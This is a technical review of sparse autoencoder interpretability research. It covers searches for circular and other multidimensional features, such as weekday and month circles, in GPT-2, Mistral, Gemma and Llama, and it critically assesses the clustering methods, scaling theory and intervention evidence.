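Engels and colleagues reused a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small and trained their own for Mistral 7B, a larger open-weight model. Bloom (2024) released the GPT-2 set in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, with one SAE for each of the model's 12 layers. Training each SAE took about three hours. Soon after the release, Bloom disclosed a bug in the code meant to revive latents that never fire, but still judged the SAEs quite good. Engels and colleagues searched the layer 7 SAE, which reconstructs 93% of the variance with an average of 57 latents firing on each token.

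For Mistral 7B, they trained SAEs at layers 8, 16 and 24 of 32. Saving the activations took about 60 hours, and training on them took 36 hours on a single V100, an older data-centre GPU. Engels released the weights as *Mistral-7B-Residual-Stream-SAEs* under the permissive MIT licence. Anyone can therefore repeat the search with both sets of SAEs. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a block dictionary with them.

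### When a feature counts as multidimensional

Activations that spread over a plane don't necessarily represent a single two-dimensional feature. They could come from two unrelated one-dimensional features that happen to be active together. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its space splits it into parts a and b that meet either of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude are their example, since knowing one says little about the other.
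- The feature is a mixture, meaning that some of its points lie in a lower-dimensional slice of the space and the rest lie outside it. Their example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has a direction of its own.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either. Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the paper also defines two scores that measure how close a cloud of points comes to meeting them. The separability index is

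S(f) = min I(a; b)

where the minimum is over rotations and I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one part reveals about the other. For a two-dimensional cloud, Engels and colleagues tried 1,000 angles and estimated the mutual information at each by counting points in a 40-by-40 grid. The name is confusing, because a high separability index means that the feature is hard to separate. A circle scores high: knowing a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions, and turning the circle doesn't change this. A round Gaussian cloud scores near zero.

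The mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

where the maximum is over directions v and offsets c. In other words, it looks for the straight band that contains the most points and reports the share of points inside it. The width of the band depends on ε, which they set to 0.1. A high value suggests that much of the cloud belongs to a lower-dimensional feature. In their tests on artificial data, they judged a cloud with 64% of its points in the band to be a likely mixture and one with 18% to be an unlikely one.

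A promising candidate therefore has a high separability index and a low mixture index. By this formula, an evenly filled ring has a mixture index of about 0.22. Seven tight, equally common clusters at the corners of a heptagon would score about 0.29, because a line can pass through two of the seven. If the clusters were exact points, the strict definition would make the heptagon a mixture, and therefore reducible. So how well the weekdays qualify as irreducible depends partly on whether activations fill the gaps between the days.

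### From decoder directions to a circle

Engels and colleagues first clustered the latents using only the decoder weights, grouping latents whose decoder directions had high cosine similarity. For GPT-2 they used spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as a network and cuts it where the links are weak. The user must set the number of clusters, and they chose 1,000.

Spectral clustering was difficult to run on all 65,536 latents of a Mistral SAE, so they built a simpler graph. They linked each latent to the two others most similar to it, deleted every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and took each connected set as a cluster. Two latents in a cluster need not be similar to each other. A Monday latent can link to a Tuesday latent, which can link to a Wednesday latent, and so on, so a cluster can include days on opposite sides of the circle.

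They then ran activations through the SAE and, for each cluster, rebuilt each activation using only that cluster's latents. This removes whatever else the SAE detects in the activation, such as the subject of the sentence. They skipped inputs on which none of the cluster's latents fired.

Finally, Engels and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the rebuilt activations vary most, and plotted the points on pairs of these directions. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components, so someone looking only at the first two could easily miss it. The first component reflected how strongly the cluster was active, which also set the circle's radius, so they say the whole shape is perhaps best thought of as a cone.

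Engels and colleagues argue that training should produce clusters of this kind, because the sparsity penalty encourages a large SAE to tile a plane with latents, and neighbouring latents in a tiling point in similar directions. The method therefore depends on tiling, which is usually considered a fault.

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, offer some support for the idea that alternatives such as weekdays share a small subspace. They trained a toy model to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, and at most one feature from each group was active at a time. The model represented the two groups in separate, orthogonal subspaces. But directions within the same subspace can still be orthogonal or opposite, so sharing a subspace doesn't guarantee high cosine similarity.

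Engels and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data, with each point drawn from one of two circles in ten-dimensional space. They trained an SAE with 64 latents and grouped the latents into two clusters, which matched the two circles exactly. This was an easy case, since the circles lay in perpendicular planes and never appeared together, and the correct number of clusters was set in advance.

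### Five circles in about 2,500 clusters

| | GPT-2 small | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the SAE | Bloom's public set | Trained by Engels and colleagues |
| Layer searched | 7 | 8 |
| Latents | About 25,000 | 65,536 |
| Training text | 300 million tokens of OpenWebText | Over 1 billion tokens of the Pile and Alpaca |
| Clusters | 1,000 | About 2,700 |
| Clusters inspected by hand | About 500 | About 2,000 |
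| Clear circles | Days, months, years of the 20th century | Days, months |

The search found only five circles, representing three concepts. Engels and colleagues say they found no other obviously interesting and clearly irreducible features in Mistral. However, they left about 500 GPT-2 clusters and 700 Mistral clusters uninspected, and they report clustering results for only one of their three Mistral SAEs.

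Plotting the clusters for inspection also took considerable computing time. The plots took up to 10 minutes per cluster for GPT-2, or at most about 80 machine-hours in total, and up to 20 minutes per cluster for Mistral, or at most about 670. If the Mistral plots took close to the maximum, they used far more machine time than training the SAEs, though at least some of the plotting ran on cheaper hardware.

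Engels and colleagues first identified the circles by eye. They then scored all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, averaging each index over up to four planes, and ranked the clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th, so starting from this ranking could have shortened the search to 28 clusters.

That saves useful work, but the evidence is only three known cases, and the ranking depends on how the scores are combined. When Engels and colleagues instead ranked each cluster by its worse position on the two indices, the months cluster fell to 105th. They also don't know whether the other high-scoring clusters are false alarms or multidimensional features that they failed to interpret.

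The circles are unlikely to be accidents of a single training run. Weekday and month circles appeared in both models, even though the SAEs had different training text and sparsity penalties and the clustering algorithms differed. Related words also fall in sensible positions in the Mistral clusters, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

### Changing the day by editing the circle

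To check whether a model uses these circles or only forms them as a by-product of training, Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and the equivalent for months. Seven starting days and seven intervals give 49 weekday prompts, and there are 144 month prompts.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
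| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months, but it does about as well as guessing on the arithmetic task. The task therefore can't show whether GPT-2 uses the circles from the public SAE, so the interventions cover only Mistral and Llama.

For each layer, they took the activations at the token naming the starting day and reduced them to their top five principal components. They then fitted a linear probe that maps each day to its position on a circle. To intervene, they moved the activation from one day's position on the circle to another's, such as from Monday to Friday. They replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts, so that only the position on the circle carried information about the starting day.

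The metric is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer for the new day, averaged over 294 weekday interventions and 1,584 month interventions. A logit is the model's score for a token before it is converted to a probability, so a negative difference means the new answer scores higher. In the early layers, editing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

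They also placed the activation at other points on the plane, from the centre out to twice the normal radius. At layer 5 of Mistral, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle, as one would expect if the angle encodes the day.

These experiments used circles fitted to labelled prompts, so they don't directly test the circle found by clustering. To test that circle, Engels and colleagues fitted the probe only within the plane of the weekday cluster from the Mistral SAE at layer 8. Interventions at layer 8 gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary probe. When they used each layer-8 probe to intervene at layer 6, the one fitted in the cluster's plane gave −2.32, while the ordinary probe had practically no effect (0.029).

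This is the best evidence in the paper that clustering can find something the model uses, and it suggests the SAE's plane is less tied to the particular prompts and layer than the fitted plane. But it covers only one cluster in one model, and the paper reports no such test for the month cluster.

The interventions also do not show how the model does the arithmetic. Engels and colleagues found a circle for the answer in Mistral's later layers and suggested that the model might compute it by a trigonometric method, which would amount to rotating the starting day around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a different mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B. To answer what month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the representation of the sum from the prompt "6+8=" into a month prompt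 at layer 18, the model tended to answer "February".

Feucht and colleagues confirmed that this model represents the starting day or month on a circle. At the last token, though, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had added the numbers. The two results are compatible because moving Monday to Friday on the circle changes the day that the model reads, and the model can still convert that day to a number before adding. The circle is therefore part of how the model represents the input, but finding one doesn't show that the model computes by moving around it.

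### A continuous ring or seven separate points

In the cluster plots, the days sit at the corners of a heptagon, with almost no points between them. Engels and colleagues looked for intermediate points by giving Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early phrases shifted the representation towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next. The researchers took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

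Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute this interpretation. They reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times rotated the representation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Unrelated phrases about rain or dust moved it about as far as clock times did.

They also moved the representation halfway towards a neighbouring day and had the model predict an hour, as in a sentence about when a train leaves. This changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move outside the weekday plane, along the direction separating late from early times, changed it by one to two hours. The model evidently represents the time of day mostly outside the weekday plane.

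Gupta and colleagues then analysed about 33,000 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday. The points for each day were widely scattered because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this shift separated the points into seven groups. Rebuilding activations from a single cluster of latents probably removes much of the same shift, which may be why the circles in the 2024 plots look so clean.

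The evidence for seven discrete states is stronger than the evidence for a continuous ring, at least for the names of days. Mistral can place other words, such as "weekend" and "winter", between the points for individual days or months, but these words are also discrete values. If there are only seven points to represent, an SAE with one latent per day loses little except the information that the seven belong together. Days of the week are then a fairly easy test for ordinary SAEs, and a continuous concept such as colour would better test whether a structured dictionary is worth training.

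### What clustering by decoder direction misses

The clustering step uses only the SAE's weights, so a group can run it on any released SAE without text or access to the language model. Activations are necessary only to rebuild and inspect the clusters. The main obstacle is the number of comparisons. A full similarity matrix has 4.3 billion entries for 65,536 latents and about 69 billion for a 262k-wide dictionary. The graph method remains practical for the larger dictionary because it can compute similarities in batches and keep only two links per latent.

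The method can fail when an SAE represents a feature with only a few latents. For example, if four latents in a plane point north, east, south and west, neighbours are at right angles and have a cosine similarity of zero, so the graph leaves all four unconnected. Five evenly spaced latents also stay unconnected, because neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.31, below the threshold of 0.5. The graph can connect latents spaced evenly around a flat circle only if there are at least six.

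Weekday latents are easier to cluster because they form a cone and share a common direction. If half of each decoder direction's squared length lies along that shared direction, neighbouring latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5 when four are evenly spaced around the circle, and about 0.81 when seven are. A circular feature without a strong shared direction would be harder to find, so the success with weekdays and months may not carry over to other features.

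When Engels and colleagues varied the threshold on the Mistral SAE, the weekday cluster survived over a fairly wide middle range. At low thresholds nearly all latents merged into one huge cluster, and at high thresholds the weekday latents separated. Changing the number of links per latent made little difference. For an unknown feature, nobody can tell in advance which threshold will isolate it.

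Wider dictionaries should make clustering work better, because they tend to place more latents in each plane, a form of feature splitting. *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, describes SAEs trained on artificial data with 1,600 circles in 200 dimensions. An SAE with 25,600 latents learned about twice as many directions per circle as one with 12,800.

But language-model SAEs don't seem to cover many features with closely spaced latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for latents whose nearest neighbour points in almost the same direction and found that they were not a very large share of the total. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97 cosine similarity, but in the one SAE examined closely, those neighbours never fired. If most manifolds have only a few widely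 spaced latents, clustering by direction will miss many of these manifolds.

A searcher could use activations earlier, grouping latents by when they fire. Leask and colleagues found that decoder similarity takes less compute than activation similarity and is a good substitute for it when comparing latents across GPT-2 SAEs, with an R² of 0.87, but only for decoder similarities above 0.5. Their result doesn't cover the widely spaced latents that the graph fails to connect. Engels and colleagues suggested linking latents if either their directions or their firing patterns are similar. Bhalla and colleagues later found that measures based on joint firing recover groups that decoder similarity misses.

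Clustering can also group latents that have similar directions but don't form one multidimensional feature. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* raises the possibility that groups of related latents in general may just be correlated one-dimensional features. At layer 7 of GPT-2, most of an ordinary SAE's month latents each fired on a single month, so their arrangement is the only reason to treat them as one feature.

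Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few circles. They may have failed to recognise some features in the plots, or most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions, which makes them hard to find by searching two-dimensional projections. The clustering method may also be too weak, or such features may be rare. Measuring how many features the method misses would require a list of those known to be in the model, and only a few circles have been confirmed.

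## Searching Gemma Scope for geometric structure

Gemma Scope offered hundreds of dictionaries, whereas Engels and colleagues had only a handful to search. Within months of its release, several of the same researchers were studying how its latents are arranged. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2024) treats the decoder directions of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B as a cloud of points and examines it at three scales. All three analyses concern how latents relate to one another, and none tests for a multidimensional feature.

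### Parallelograms among related concepts

At the smallest scale, the structures are parallelograms and trapezoids, which Li and colleagues call crystals. The parallelogram is familiar from word vectors. If a model has one direction for "make this female", then woman minus man should roughly equal queen minus king, and the four words form a parallelogram. If the two differences are parallel but unequal in length, the shape is a trapezoid. For example, Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern form a trapezoid in which the shared direction leads from a country to its capital.

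"The Geometry of Concepts" searched for crystals by computing the difference between every pair of decoder directions and grouping the differences with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Each group should correspond to one relation, such as country to capital. The search found mostly noise.

To find out why, they switched from latents to the model's own activations in an early layer, where many latents correspond to single tokens. They took word pairs with known relations from an existing dataset. Even these rarely formed good parallelograms, because other properties of the words distorted the shapes. At layer 0, the largest component of the differences mainly reflected word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words.

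Li and colleagues removed these distractions with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which takes groups labelled in advance and finds the directions along which they differ most relative to the spread within each group. After they projected the activations onto those directions, differences for the same relation formed tight clusters and the expected shapes appeared.

The paper's abstract presents crystals as part of the structure of SAE latents, but the parallelograms the paper shows come from activations. LDA requires the relations to be specified beforehand, so it can clean up known relations but not discover new ones. With 2,304 dimensions, it can also separate small groups by chance, so the parallelograms would be more convincing if they also appeared in word pairs that weren't used to fit LDA.

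Even a perfect parallelogram would not be a multidimensional feature by Engels and colleagues' definition. The parallelogram formed by man, woman, king and queen has gender along one side and royalty along the other. If gender and royalty vary independently, its plane consists of two one-dimensional features.

### Latents that fire together

At the middle scale, Li and colleagues tested whether latents that fire in the same documents also point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents, in blocks of 256 tokens, through one layer 12 SAE with 16k latents and an L0 of 41. They counted two latents as co-occurring if both had an activation above 1 somewhere in the same block.

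They tried five ways of turning these counts into a score for each pair. The one that agreed best with the geometry was the phi coefficient,

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁•m₀•m•₁m•₀)

where m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both latents fire, m₀₀ the number in which neither does, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only one does. The terms under the root are the totals for each latent firing and not firing. Phi is 1 for latents that always fire together and 0 for unrelated ones.

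Spectral clustering on these scores, without any information about direction, divided the latents into groups that the paper calls lobes. With two lobes, one was active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one active on short messages and dialogue and another active on scientific papers.

Li and colleagues checked in two ways whether the lobes also occupy different regions of space. First, they clustered the latents again by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and measured the overlap between the two sets of clusters. It was 954 standard deviations above the overlap with shuffled labels. Second, they trained a classifier on 80% of the latents to predict a latent's lobe from its direction. On the remaining 20%, it outperformed a classifier trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

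Those numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is. With 16,000 latents, even a modest tendency lies many standard deviations from zero. Random scatter was also implausible to begin with, since we would expect latents about code to be at least somewhat separate from latents about conversation.

The result gives some support to clustering by decoder direction, because it shows that direction and joint firing carry overlapping information, at least in layer 12. The link is weaker in layer 0. But a lobe contains thousands of latents that can fire 200 tokens apart. A block of 256 tokens is too coarse to show whether direction and firing also agree for seven latents on one circle.

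*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (Mendel, 2024) argues that the weekday circle was interesting because the days lie in order, not because they have similar directions or share a subspace. Lobes show only that features have similar directions.

### The shape of the whole cloud

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues found that the variance of the decoder directions falls off roughly as a power law across principal components. Their starting hypothesis was that the directions spread out equally, like a round Gaussian cloud. The variance falls most steeply in the middle of the model, with a slope of −0.47 at layer 12, against −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. At these slopes, the hundredth component has about a ninth of the variance of the first at layer 12 and about a third at layer 0. The variance of the model's raw activations declines much more gently.

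They suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer directions, though they haven't tested this. An elongated cloud may not contain any circles, so a searcher can't use the slopes to decide where to look for one.

A measure of clustering might have been more useful for choosing which layers to search first. Li and colleagues define "clustering entropy" as the amount by which the cloud's entropy falls below that of a Gaussian with the same covariance, so a more clustered cloud should score higher. But they report both that the latents are strongly clustered in the middle layers and that clustering entropy is reduced there. These can't both be true under their definition, so the result doesn't help with choosing layers.

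### How a dictionary divides its latents

When a suite includes SAEs of several widths, the extra latents in a wider SAE could represent rare concepts that the narrower one missed, or they could cut a common manifold into smaller pieces. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath work out when each should happen.

They assume that each latent serves only one feature, that its direction lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are perpendicular. Absorption breaks these assumptions in practice, as they acknowledge. But with them, the expected loss becomes a simple sum,

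Loss = Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = N

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents it gets, Lᵢ is the remaining loss on that feature, and N is the width. Training then amounts to dividing N latents among the features in the cheapest way.

If every feature is either present or absent, one latent is enough for each. The best dictionary with N latents gives one to each of the N most common features, so doubling its width doubles the number of features it represents.

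A manifold can keep absorbing latents, because each new one lets the SAE tile it a little more finely. Suppose the loss on a feature falls as nᵢ^(−β), so that a small β means slow but lasting gains, and suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α). At the optimum, one more latent must bring the same benefit wherever it goes, which gives

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

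If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, the most common manifolds take up a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary gets, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, if α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, widening the dictionary 64-fold, from 16k to 1M latents, multiplies the number of features found by only about 18.

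One manifold can be enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed only one latent. With β far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because the other 97 million latents were used on the manifold.

### What Gemma Scope says about α and β

Michaud and colleagues tried to determine whether real SAEs behave like this but couldn't. To estimate α, they sorted the latents of some Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire and measured how quickly the frequency drops. The slope was −0.74 for an SAE with 16k latents and −0.57 for one with 32k, from which they inferred an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

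That reading doesn't match their formula, in which frequency falls as i^−(1+α). The measured slopes would make α negative, between −0.43 and −0.26, so β could never be smaller than α. This would imply that Gemma Scope is safe from runaway tiling, but Michaud and colleagues warn that the firing frequencies of latents aren't the frequencies of features. A frequently active manifold split among a thousand latents looks like a thousand rarer features, so tiling could itself produce a shallow slope.

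To estimate β, they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. When the points lay on a hollow sphere in six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling slowly, with β around 0.05, and the higher-dimensional spheres could occupy at least 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, with the SAE having learned a pair of opposite directions for each axis. This happened with both ReLU SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, the kind in Gemma Scope.

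Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against runaway tiling, because real features seem to vary in strength. The weekday circle varies in strength, which is why Engels and colleagues described it as a cone.

An SAE might cover a smoothly varying concept with four latents whose decoder directions are at right angles. Clustering by decoder similarity can't connect these latents, so the search would miss the concept.

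More direct evidence would be many latents with nearly identical neighbours. Gemma Scope has few of these. In one closely studied SAE, one latent in each such pair never fired, and many of those that did fire responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold of digits or letters before the sparsity penalty switched off one latent in each pair. Close neighbours were much more common in an SAE they trained on Inception-v1, an image classifier, though some could be duplicates.

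### Whether to choose the widest SAE

The widest dictionary in a suite is therefore not an obvious choice. If common manifolds absorb latents as the dictionary widens, most of the extra latents tile those manifolds more finely. Otherwise, the extra latents represent rarer concepts, but the same few latents as before may cover a common manifold, making it no easier to spot.

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) used all 844 of Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B to estimate how fast reconstruction error falls as width grows in each of the 68 layers. Near five-sixths of the way through the model, the error falls roughly as the width to the power −0.15, so an SAE eight times as wide has about a quarter less error. The benefit is smaller in the middle and final layers.

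Layers with more curved activations gained less from width, and curvature was the best single predictor of this benefit in both models. Curvature and the number of dimensions in which the activations vary locally together predicted the benefit in blocks of layers left out of the fit, with an R² of 0.83 and 0.96 for the two models, better than any formula based on depth alone. In a separate experiment on 150 artificial manifolds, curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest width, while dimension mostly determined how quickly the error fell as width increased.

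This fits the idea that flat directions approximate curved shapes poorly. It is weaker evidence about any particular concept, because the curvature is that of all the layer's activations together. Gemma Scope's SAEs also weren't all trained on the same number of tokens, so the measured benefit of width includes some effect of training length.

The 16k dictionaries remain a good place to start, and a wider one is worth trying next if the concept is rare or a search of the narrow one finds nothing. A searcher could also use the SAEs of different widths at layer 12 of the 2B model to test which regime applies, by counting the latents in each that respond to a known manifold. A count that keeps rising with width would suggest tiling, while a flat count would mean that the extra latents represent other things. Neither Michaud's group nor Zaher's reports such a count.

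### A search for triangles in Gemma 2 9B

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) comes closer than Li and colleagues' work to searching for multidimensional features. Small transformers trained on artificial sequences are known to represent their uncertainty about a hidden state as a point in a simplex (a triangle, tetrahedron or higher-dimensional equivalent). Each corner stands for one state, and a point in the middle stands for a mixture of states. Levinson looked for similar shapes in a Gemma Scope SAE with 16k latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

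He grouped the decoder directions into sets that each lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, once with 512 groups and once with 768. For each group he rebuilt the activations using only its latents, as Engels and colleagues had done, and fitted simplices with different numbers of corners. Thirteen groups looked promising, 11 as triangles and two as tetrahedra. Random groups of the same sizes produced three candidates, which he kept for comparison.

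A set of latents can form a triangle without the model using positions inside it, for instance if each latent responds to a different kind of text. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicts the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent in the group. He ran this test for 50 tokens, separately for points near a corner and points in the interior. Five groups passed at least one of the two tests.

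| Group (Levinson's interpretation) | Latents | Tokens predicted better, near corners | Tokens predicted better, interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role, with specialised vocabulary | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| Syntactic complexity | 22 | 100% | 58% |
| Function words, nouns and predicates | 22 | 0% | 100% |
| Grammatical person and complexity | 10 | 0% | 84% |
| Grammatical person | 6 | 98% | 16% |
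| Best of the three random groups | 17–51 | 22% | 0% |

Five real groups passed and no random ones did, which Levinson treats as his central result. But three random groups make a very small control group. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes would come from the 13 real groups about 29% of the time. The screening step is better evidence, since it let through 13 real groups and only three random ones.

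The test also compares two or three coordinates with a single latent, so a group made of two unrelated one-dimensional features could pass if each is useful for prediction. Passing therefore shows that no single latent predicts as well as the group, but not that the feature is irreducible.

Levinson also tried steering the model towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. The grammatical-person group scored 0.419, above the random groups' 0.150 to 0.358. He notes that it is the only group to succeed at both prediction and steering, but the other four groups that passed the prediction test were not steered because their corners were too hard to recognise. Even in the grammatical-person group, the judge almost never recognised the second-person corner. The effect came from the line between first and third person,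 which looks more like a single direction than a triangle.

Out of 16,000 latents, the search found five candidates that need more work and no confirmed multidimensional feature. It covered one layer and fitted only simplices, so it could not have identified a circular feature as circular.

### Other work on known concepts and on curvature

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, started with known concepts. They ran prompts about months, weekdays and chemical elements through public SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B and clustered the activations before and after encoding. For Gemma at layer 19, the number of clusters fell from 21 to 18 for months and from eight to six for weekdays. They take this as a sign that encoding merges similar meanings. But neither weekday count is seven, and cluster counts can't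 show whether the days are still in order around a circle.

Another possible shortcut is to look for planes on which the model's computation is unusually curved. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, tested this at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Holonomy is the rotation that a pair of axes picks up when carried around a small loop, and it is zero on a flat surface. Richards preregistered the prediction that planes spanned by two active latents would have more holonomy than planes spanned by one active and one inactive latent. The planes with two active latents had about 25% less, with a 95% interval of 14% to 36%. Richards leaves the cause open. He paired the latents that were most strongly active on each token, and these may not belong to the same concept. The result therefore concerns relations between latents and gives no reason to use holonomy to find multidimensional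 features.

Peng and colleagues used a simpler approach on an SAE they had trained on a text-embedding model, and it would also work on a released suite. They picked 12 latents related to months, recorded how strongly each fired on many texts, and ran PCA on those activations. This revealed geometric structure without using the decoder directions, but it requires someone to know which latents to pick.

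### The newer suites

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a search for unknown manifolds in Gemma Scope 2 or Qwen-Scope. The studies that name Llama Scope have used it for other purposes. The closest work on a Llama model is by Bhalla and colleagues, who grouped latents that fire together in an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and found both known manifolds and possible new ones.

Researchers mostly use the newer suites to examine single latents, as in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) uses PCA to plot Gemma 3 4B's activations and separately selects the Gemma Scope 2 latents that respond most to each of four classes of sentence, but it doesn't group those latents.

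Levinson has published his code, so a search of Gemma Scope 2 would be fairly easy to start. A failed search of Qwen-Scope would be harder to interpret if its SAEs typically have higher reconstruction error than Gemma Scope 2's. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports an error of about 34% for the Qwen-Scope SAE at layer 31 of Qwen3-8B and about 14% for Gemma Scope 2 on two Gemma 3 models, though the models and layers differ, so this isn't a clean comparison.

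## How ordinary sparse autoencoders represent known manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B

Engels and colleagues couldn't tell how many multidimensional features their search had missed. Bhalla and colleagues instead started with concepts whose shapes they could already plot, such as days, colours and temperatures, and looked at how ordinary SAEs divide each one among latents. Their results help anyone searching a released dictionary decide which latents to group and how far to trust the groups.

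### An activation as a sum of points on manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation x as

x = Σ_{i∈S} mᵢ + ε

where mᵢ is a point on manifold i, S is the small set of manifolds present on that token, and ε is noise. On the word "Tuesday" in a sentence about a heatwave, one term might be a point on the weekday circle and another a point on a curve of temperatures. A single angle locates a point on a circle, but the circle occupies a plane, so an SAE needs directions that span two dimensions to represent it.

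This model rules out some older methods. Classical subspace clustering assigns each data point to one subspace, but here an activation belongs to several manifolds at once. Finding the manifolds therefore requires grouping the latents rather than the activations.

The model is also an argument against dictionaries made of points, which store landmarks in activation space and rebuild each activation as a weighted average of a few of them. Each landmark would represent a combination, such as Tuesday in hot weather, so no subset of landmarks isolates the weekdays. Bhalla and colleagues prove a version of this for two manifolds in perpendicular subspaces. The distance from every landmark to the first manifold is at least roughly the smallest length that the second manifold contributes. An SAE adds up the contributions of its latents, so a searcher can keep the weekday latents and drop the rest.

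### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE can represent a manifold in three ways. In capture, a small fixed set of latents spans the manifold's subspace and represents every point on it, like the axes of a graph. In shattering, each latent responds to its own region of the manifold, with little overlap, so the active latent changes from one region to the next. In dilution, several latents fire at each point and the active set changes gradually along the manifold, so it takes many partly redundant latents to represent the whole manifold. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.

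Bhalla and colleagues give an example in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plainer account of the work published by the interpretability company Goodfire. One latent, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at one end of the temperature manifold, and another, labelled as extreme heat, fires at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the two latents belong to one scale.

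SAEs can use many latents to tile even a simple shape. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* describes SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on points from a single circle. These SAEs could use dozens of latents on the circle before the loss stopped improving.

### When an SAE is guaranteed to capture a manifold

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from three conditions. Let the manifold lie in a k-dimensional subspace, shifted from the origin if necessary, and let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two decoder directions in the dictionary. The theorem requires that:

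- some set S* of exactly k latents spans the manifold's subspace;
- μ < 1/(2k − 1);
- the SAE reconstructs every point of the manifold with an error of at most λ.

The latents in S* can then reconstruct the manifold without help from the others:

‖x − Σ_{i∈S*} zᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ = O(λ)

Here x is a point on the manifold, measured from the subspace's offset, zᵢ(x) is the activation of latent i, and dᵢ is its decoder direction. O(λ) means the error is at most a constant times λ.

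The proof compares the SAE's activations with the one combination of the k latents that gives the point exactly. The two produce nearly the same vector. If the dictionary's directions are all close to perpendicular, latents outside S* can't substitute for those inside it, so their total activation must be small, and dropping them adds little error. The constant grows without limit as μ approaches 1/(2k − 1).

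The second condition is very strict. For a plane, μ must be below 1/3, so no two directions in the dictionary may be closer than about 71°. For a three-dimensional subspace, the limit is about 78°. The weekday cluster in Mistral 7B came from linking latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and a single such pair anywhere in a dictionary violates the condition.

The theorem also assumes that latents are computed by orthogonal matching pursuit, which is a better encoder than an SAE has. This method picks the direction that best fits the activation, then the direction that best fits what remains, and so on. It can use negative weights, but an SAE's latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to cover a circle centred on the offset. Among any three directions in a plane, two have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 in absolute value, so the theorem can't apply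 to an ordinary SAE that covers such a circle. A circle centred far enough from the offset, as in the weekday cone, may avoid the problem, because positive amounts of three perpendicular directions can reach all of it.

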